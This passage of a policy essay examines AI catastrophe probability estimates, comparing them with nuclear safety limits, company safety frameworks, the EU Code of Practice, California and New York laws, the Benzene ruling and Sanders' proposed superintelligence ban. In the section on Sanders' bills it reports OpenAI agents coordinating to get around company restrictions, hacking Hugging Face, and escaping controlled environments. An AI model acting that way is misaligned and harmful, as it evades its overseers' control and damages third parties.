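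The top two rows are the fairest comparison, because a 1% chance that everyone dies is also a 1% chance of death for each person. That 1% is 100 times one of the two ONR levels and 10,000 times the other, so a writer can accurately cite either multiple.

Experts in the Delphi study gave 18 of the 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, or about 2.1% a year. Neil Thompson of MIT, who worked on the study, said in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) that risks at that level "would be treated as intolerable" in nuclear power or aviation. He is right about how those regulators would react, but the study counted losses of more than $100 billion as catastrophes even if nobody died, while the nuclear levels in the table count only deaths.

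Even some of the lowest estimates fail the test. The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave a median of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, or about 1 in 64,000 a year if spread evenly. That is below the unacceptable level for an individual but above the level at which ONR would consider a single site's risk of killing 100 people unacceptable. AI would therefore fail that standard at either 20% or 0.12%, although the difference matters a great deal for many decisions.

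The comparison misleads if readers mistake the AI figure for a measured failure rate. Much of a reactor estimate is based on records of pumps, valves and power supplies, while Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief. Saying that AI is "10,000 times more dangerous than a nuclear plant is allowed to be" presents his belief as a fact about the technology.

Converting the estimate to a yearly rate adds another distortion. Hubinger worries about future superintelligence, so on his view the risk may be far below 1% this year and far above it in some later year. A safety limit applies to a particular plant in its present condition, whereas his estimate covers every AI system that anyone might build over ten years.

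Another difference is that a p(doom) can include an allowance for the unforeseen, whereas a reactor calculation mostly adds up known faults. If nuclear engineers gave gut estimates that allowed for mistakes in their own analysis, their figures would probably be higher than those in their safety reports. That would narrow the gap, but even if they raised their figures fourfold, to match how far core melts have exceeded the 1975 prediction, the change would be small compared with a factor of 10,000.

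Despite these objections, the nuclear comparison is still useful on the burden of proof. A nuclear operator must show that its plant is safe enough before it gets permission to run it. No AI developer could now show that the risk of extinction from its future systems is below one in a million a year, or even below 1 in 10,000. Under nuclear rules, that would be a reason to refuse permission even if the true risk were zero. This doesn't settle whether AI should face such rules, since early aircraft could not have met today's limit for aircraft either.

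### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed in 2024 that AI companies set risk thresholds too. For example, a company might limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the probability that criminals cause a given amount of damage. Such a threshold directly limits the harm people care about, but nobody can yet estimate these probabilities reliably.

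The usual alternative is a *capability threshold*, a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards. A company might decide, for example, that any system able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus needs stronger protection. Testers can check an ability far more easily than they can estimate the probability of an attack. But the harm also depends on who uses the system, what else they need and how well the targets defend themselves, so a capability threshold alone isn't enough to judge whether the safeguards are too weak or stronger than necessary.

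Koessler and her colleagues therefore recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a system. They think regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds, and that these should count for more as risk estimates improve.

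A hypothetical company decides that its system may add at most 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) a year to the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Its analysts estimate that a system which passes a certain laboratory-skills test would add 0.2% a year if released without safeguards. Safeguards would have to stop 95% of the attacks to reduce that to 0.01%. The company therefore won't release a system that passes the test until its safeguards stop 95% of simulated attacks. Staff can check the test result and the safeguards without estimating the probability of disaster, because the analysts did that when they wrote the rule.

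If the analysts' 0.2% should have been 2%, the safeguards would need to stop 99.5% of attacks, not 95%, and the company would unknowingly be accepting ten times its stated limit. This is a good reason not to base the decision on the calculation alone. It is also a reason to publish the calculation, so that outsiders can challenge the 0.2%. If they saw only the 95% rule, they could not tell whether the company had chosen that figure carefully or for convenience.

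*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that under established standards, an organization sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and compares the results with them afterward. The order matters because a company that measures its system first can always choose a criterion that the system meets.

Under other proposals, some decisions would not depend on probabilities at all. Jackson and colleagues cite work by Touzet and others that calls for firm guarantees against events that society finds categorically unacceptable, and for probability estimates of the rest. This resembles the aviation rule that no single failure may bring down an aircraft. A guarantee against extinction would be attractive because its probability is the hardest to estimate, but engineers don't know how to provide one for advanced AI.

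### What companies have committed to

After an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks that explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds described in words. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift" toward a biological weapon, which names a real concern but doesn't specify how much help is meaningful.

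Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. The frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" but gave no way to measure them. Many also left the company considerable discretion, for instance with wording that it "may consider" a pause in development.

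A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54% overall. It would score 75% on governance, which covers matters such as audits and who makes decisions, but only 39% on analyzing and evaluating risk. Companies can copy an audit committee from a bank, but nobody yet has a good method for estimating AI risk that they could copy.

The scores warrant some caution. Most of the scorers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the ideal they scored against, so a low score partly means that a company didn't follow SaferAI's design. They judged what the documents promised, which may differ from what companies do, and some frameworks have probably changed since. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But their finding on risk tolerance hardly depends on the scoring system, because a reader can check whether a framework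 states a maximum acceptable probability.

They also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. This is a version of *marginal risk*, the risk that a system adds to what already exists. The sensible argument for it is that if criminals can get the same help from a rival's product, withholding a product protects nobody and deprives honest customers of its benefits. Marginal risk is also the right measure of what one company's decision would change.

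Limits on marginal risk can let the total risk grow, because each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 1%, and each company may add up to 0.2 percentage points to the risk from systems already on the market. After ten releases the chance can reach 3%, even though every company has kept to its limit. If a careless company then releases a system that raises the chance to 5%, every rival can match that system and report a marginal risk of almost zero.

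Fixing the baseline at a date, or at a world without advanced AI, would stop the drift. Someone would then have to divide the total allowance among the companies, as the British aviation authority divided its allowance among 100 faults. That was easy when one manufacturer was responsible for all 100, but AI companies compete, and none of them can enforce the total.

### The EU's Code of Practice

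The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. A company can show that it complies by signing the 2025 Code of Practice and sending its safety framework to the EU's AI Office.

The Code requires signatories to model how each systemic risk could lead to harm and to estimate the probability and severity of that harm. They must use "state of the art" methods, but the Code doesn't define these, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are. An estimate may be a probability, a word such as "moderate", or a position in a grid of likelihood against harm.

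Signatories to the Code have to define tiers of risk, mainly in terms of what their models can do, and explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must allow a margin for error and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. The Code sets no maximum probability for any harm, so one company could accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths and another a 1 in 100 chance, and both could describe their risk as "moderate".

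Leaving a numerical limit out of the Code is defensible for now, because companies could adjust an unreliable risk calculation until it passed. But the Code could have required each signatory to state its own limit. Even rough figures would let the AI Office see which companies accept the most risk and whether any company had quietly raised its limit between models.

### A threshold from a conditional forecast

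Such a figure might come from a survey like the one the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2025. It asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of performance, such as matching a team of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

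That raises the expected frequency from about once in 330 years to once in 67, and the chance over a decade from 3% to 14%. Unlike a general p(doom), the forecast specifies a harm and a period, and the increase depends on an ability that testers can check. The experts estimated that safeguards such as mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and protections built into the AI models would bring the risk back close to 0.3% a year.

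A regulator could turn this into a rule. Suppose it will tolerate an increase of 0.1 percentage points a year. The experts expect an increase of 1.2 points if AI passes the virology test, so passing the test becomes the capability threshold, and the safeguards have to remove at least 1.1 points, or about 92% of the added risk. The forecast suggests this is feasible, but no AI company could do it alone, because the firms that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen their orders.

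The regulator would have to limit the increase in risk from AI rather than the total risk. At 0.3% a year, the risk before AI is already 300 times the level at which a British nuclear site's risk of killing 100 people becomes unacceptable, so no AI safeguard could bring the total below a limit like that. A fixed baseline of 0.3% would also avoid the drift that comes from comparing each new system with its competitors.

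The numbers are still the opinions of a small group of experts. Checking them against events is hardly practical, because it would take about 200 years without such an epidemic to rule out a rate of 1.5% a year with 95% confidence. Trials of how much AI helps people with laboratory work could test one step in the experts' reasoning much sooner.

The experts and superforecasters were badly wrong about timing. They expected the abilities to arrive in 2030 or later, but by the time the Institute published the study, its work with the biosecurity organization SecureBio indicated that AI already had some of them. A rule timed to the forecast would have come into force years too late. A capability threshold takes effect whenever a system passes the test, so it can work without a correct forecast, provided safeguards are ready by then. The 1.5% estimate may also have been too low for the year in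 which the ability arrived, because experts who thought they were describing the 2030s may have assumed better vaccines and stricter DNA screening than the world had in 2025.

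## What legislators take from the estimates

A regulator can't enforce a numerical limit on AI risk until someone decides how much risk is acceptable. The two American states with laws on catastrophic AI risk largely left that decision to the companies. The strictest bill in Congress would ban systems based on what they can do. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced it, has quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20%, but the bill's rules do not depend on the probability of disaster.

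### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers who train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of these things:

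- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The definition specifies the harm exactly but not how probable it must be. Lawyers call a risk foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated it, and that can include an accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance. "Material" means roughly that the risk is big enough to matter, so one court could set the threshold at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000.

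California's SB 53 puts 51 deaths and the death of everyone in the same category. A legislator could therefore vote for it without any opinion on p(doom), since forecasts of smaller harms would be reason enough. The median expert in LEAP gave a 62% chance by 2050 to an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. SB 53 also counts serious injuries and sets its damage threshold at $1 billion, although it covers fewer causes.

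Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they judge whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. As under the EU's Code of Practice, each company chooses its own thresholds, so a company can comply even if its head of alignment science puts the chance of extinction above 10%. The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It probably permits an honest guess, but a company could break the law by publishing a reassuring figure it didn't believe.

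New York came closer to regulating the size of the risk. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Courts would have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable, much as they do under the Hand formula. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, adopted in early 2026, removed the ban on release and aligned the definition of catastrophic risk with California's. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

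### The Benzene test

Federal regulators have sometimes had to prove more. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia at high doses, but the agency had little evidence about doses near the old limit. It assumed that no amount of a carcinogen is safe and set the lowest limit that industry could meet.

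The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that OSHA first had to show that the old limit left workers facing a "significant" risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor significant. OSHA needed substantial evidence that a significant risk was more likely than not, though it didn't need an exact probability and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

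Nearly all the published estimates of AI catastrophe are large enough to pass the significant-risk test applied to OSHA's benzene limit. Even the skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave a median of 0.12%, or about 1 in 800. Supporting evidence would be harder for an AI regulator to provide, because it has no exposed population to study. OSHA could go back to studies of exposed workers, and in 1987 it reissued the stricter limit with an estimate that the older one would cause dozens of extra leukemia deaths for every 1,000 workers exposed over a working life.

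The requirement that a significant risk be "more likely than not" would also make AI harder to regulate. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a type of AI system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a 70% chance that it carries none. The overall risk is 3%, which is 30 times the level in Stevens's gasoline example. But the system is more likely than not to be harmless, so the regulator would not meet the requirement. Justice Thurgood Marshall similarly objected in his dissent that the plurality made workers bear the burden of scientific uncertainty.

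The Benzene decision interpreted a workplace safety statute and doesn't bind Congress, which can ban an activity without first proving that it is dangerous. The decision would matter more if Congress created an AI regulator and told it to act against serious risks, because a court might then require the regulator to show that a risk was serious before acting on it.

### Hinton's number in the Senate

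In March 2026, Sanders put a probability of AI catastrophe into a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill opens with findings, where sponsors give their reasons. One finding quotes Hinton as seeing a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will "wipe us out", but omits his warning that such numbers are wild guesses. Most of the quotations around it concern jobs, such as a prediction by the head of Ford that AI will eliminate half of American white-collar work.

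None of the bill's rules uses Hinton's estimate. The moratorium would cover, for example, sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have liquid cooling. It would end once Congress had passed laws on AI safety, workers' share of the profits, electricity bills and union jobs, among other things.

On 29 April Sanders convened a panel at the Capitol with two researchers based in North America and, by video, two from China. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that all four agreed Hinton's odds were not overstated. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, thought the risk was "likely to be a lot higher than 20%", but he was estimating the chance that civilization collapses if AI development goes unregulated. That outcome is broader than extinction and his estimate is conditional, so he could hold it and still agree exactly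 with Hinton. The panel's agreement is also weak evidence, because all four were invited by a senator who was already worried about the risk.

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, then announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Evan Hubinger's post made p(doom) front-page news. Their case in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* rests on events and company promises. In July more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had got onto the internet and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents had hacked another firm, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assignment. Sanders and Casar also listed past statements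 by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. Ten House members from both parties similarly cited agents that had escaped controlled environments when they urged their leaders that month to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, contains no probability either. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems permanently and pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies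 could face a "corporate death penalty".

The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions and help design weapons of mass destruction (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). These are capability thresholds, so inspectors could test for them. But "could lead to" is as vague about probability as Jacob Coxon's "could kill us all".

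In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders called AI a national emergency. He wrote in a post that day that AI's creators see "a significant chance of eliminating our species" (quoted in Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). His March bill had given a percentage, but here he used "significant", the word the government had to support with evidence in the Benzene case. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, quotes him as allowing that the experts' fears may be misplaced but saying he would "rather be safe than sorry". He plans to reintroduce the ban when the new Congress meets in January, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*.

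### How opponents answered

The bill's critics mostly haven't offered a lower estimate. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, argued that AI's benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks "remain speculative". It added that a ban would give China an advantage and do nothing to eliminate the underlying risks. President Trump also talks about AI as a race with China, and told the United Nations that his government would only encourage superintelligence, Common Dreams reported.

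The point about China affects how much of the risk a ban would remove, which can matter more than p(doom). Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe whoever builds it, and that without a ban there is a 90% chance that someone will, so the total risk is 9%. If an American ban on its own lowers the chance of anyone building it to 75%, the risk falls to 7.5%. If adding a treaty that other countries obey lowers that chance to 20%, the risk falls to 2%. The ban then removes nearly five times as much risk with the treaty as without it, and that ratio stays the same if the 10% is really 1%. Sanders and Casar accept part of this, because their bill would make an international ban a goal of American foreign policy.

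Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That general objection is weak, because governments restrict explosives and plutonium for the same reason. The bill's details support a stronger objection. One characteristic it lists is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors claim in their own press release of 23 September, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI. By that account the bill would outlaw systems now in use, and its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

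Some people who worry about superintelligence also had reservations about the bill. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but called for a more measured approach. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* described the bill as unlikely to pass in Congress, which Republicans controlled at the time.

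### The argument from public justification

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the most developed case against using the estimates in law.

1. A government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. It shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. If the reason is a probability, officials must be able to explain where it came from, and they can only get that explanation from the forecaster.
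3. A forecaster can convince a skeptic with past cases, with a reliable theory, or with a record of good judgment on similar questions. For extinction by AI, nobody has any of these.
4. Governments therefore shouldn't use such estimates to justify restrictions on AI.

Philosophers call the first premise a requirement of public justification. It protects citizens from officials with strong private convictions, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it matters most when a policy burdens people heavily and unequally. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would hurt the companies and researchers who build on those models. Taken literally, the premise would rule out most taxes and many wars, because reasonable people reject the case for them. But Narayanan and Kapoor allow that forecasts behind lower-stakes policies, such as preparing for job losses, don't have to satisfy every reasonable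 person, so in effect the harsher a policy is, the better the reasons for it must be.

The second premise is hard to dispute. A senator who quotes Hinton's 10–20% can't explain the figure any better than Hinton can.

The third is mostly right about extinction, which has no agreed reference class and no forecasts that have been scored for accuracy. It is less convincing about the testable steps toward a disaster, because a legislator can show the public the test results.

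Even if the premises hold, the conclusion applies only to restrictions that depend on the estimates, and very little existing or proposed law depends on them. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act don't use them. Sanders and Casar mainly cited escaped agents and broken promises, which anyone can look up. Those incidents are far less severe than extinction, so the sponsors need an argument that connects the two, but the public can examine that argument too.

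Narayanan and Kapoor also describe how the numbers mislead. Experts express vague fears as precise-looking figures, and policymakers take only a vague fear from them. Their example is Lina Khan, who bewildered experts when, as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower, or 0.015%, before calling themselves techno-optimists.

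Khan's 15% is the midpoint of Hinton's range. She took the figure as grounds for optimism, while Sanders put the range in a bill to stop the construction of data centers. Since the estimate fits both attitudes, it clearly didn't produce either of them. Sanders went from "10 to 20 percent" in March to "a significant chance" in December, and so seems to have turned the number back into words.

In the introduction to the 2026 repost of their essay, they say they are writing for the people who receive the numbers, especially policymakers, who may assume that a validated method produced them. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and they don't expect safety advocates to stop using probabilities. They would prefer blunt words, such as the 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, although they strongly disagree with that statement.

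### The replies

Aryeh Englander, commenting on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that first published the essay, agreed that the forecasts are unreliable but thought that this uncertainty applies to both sides of the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. That is also a prediction about an unprecedented event, and it has no better reference class than Hinton's prediction. They could instead argue that people should be left free when nobody knows the risk, which requires no prediction, but that argument depends on who bears the burden of proof. Another reader pointed out that the harm from restrictions is uncertain too, and that stopping AI could do enormous damage.

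Several readers replied that a government can't avoid judging the risk by declining to estimate it. One wrote on AI Snake Oil that any choice of priorities reflects a decision about likelihood, however uncertain the person choosing claims to be. If a legislature could pay for a safeguard that works against AI extinction and does nothing, it is acting as if the probability were too low to justify the expense. This argument doesn't establish the probability or support anyone's estimate of 10%, but it does mean that ignoring the estimates isn't neutral. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor action, but through policies that would help even if the risk is negligible.

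One reader reversed the example of a forecaster who predicts an alien landing. If we had reliable but vague news that aliens would arrive in 20 years, we would have no past cases and no useful theory, but few people would conclude that governments should do nothing. The comparison assumes that the aliens are coming, but it is disputed whether anyone will build superintelligence, though several large companies say they are trying to.

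Giving estimates as numbers can also reveal disagreements that are easy to miss when people use the same words. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior intelligence official, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. People debating AI often use similar phrases. A Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders bill called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, which could mean 40% if he sees several other possibilities, or 95%. A Politico poll that Giella cites found that about two in three Americans see at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but it is unclear what probability they consider moderate.

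In the comments on the essay, a reader who suspected the risk was very low split an AI takeover into five steps and gave them probabilities of 95%, 65%, 20%, 50% and 15%, which multiply to about 0.9%. This let a second reader object to particular steps. He doubted that aligning AI would ever become trivially easy, and argued that even if any one project is unlikely to end in disaster, many companies are building many systems. The two didn't agree, but each could see which step the other would have to change.

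Sanders's bill loses this advantage by citing only Hinton's estimate in its findings. Readers could have learned more from seeing it next to the superforecasters' 0.38% and the safety leaders' 25%. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available but points out that policymakers can ask experts for more than probabilities, such as what evidence would change their minds.

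### Who should have to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They write that low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if people ever used them to call for restrictions. Placing the burden there fits the Benzene decision, but American law sometimes puts it on the company instead. A drug company must show that a new medicine is "safe and effective" before selling it, and Sanders's March bill applies the same phrase to AI products. Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk.

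A practical reason to make developers prove more is that they have the models, the test results and the records of what went wrong. If the regulator has to prove danger, a developer may be better off not looking for it, the same perverse incentive that Ramakrishnan found in liability law. Some developers now accept part of the burden of proof. According to Phillips, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote at the end of November that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to progress beyond successive capability thresholds.

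The opposite worry is that a strict burden on developers could work as a ban, as the stronger form of the precautionary principle would. Proposed bans differ in what would lift them. Hinton and others have called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely, which developers could in principle achieve. The Sanders and Casar ban is permanent, so even with evidence of safety, Congress would have to change the law to end it.

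Both sides therefore bear some of the burden of proof. A law like SB 53, which mostly makes companies publish their plans and report accidents, does little harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary, and the incidents of 2026 are reason enough for it. A permanent ban backed by 20-year prison sentences needs a much stronger case. Its sponsors should have to show that it would lower the risk even if other countries carried on, which can't be established from any p(doom). But companies that try to build superintelligence also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. If they want to go ahead, they and their allies must do more than call the danger speculative, because a speculative risk can still be large.

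Congress could also pay for better evidence. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Department of Energy set up a program to evaluate advanced AI, partly to inform Congress about existential threats. Its tests could show whether a system deceives its operators or resists shutdown, which would help whichever side had to prove its case. They would provide much less evidence about superintelligence, because the department can only test systems that already exist.
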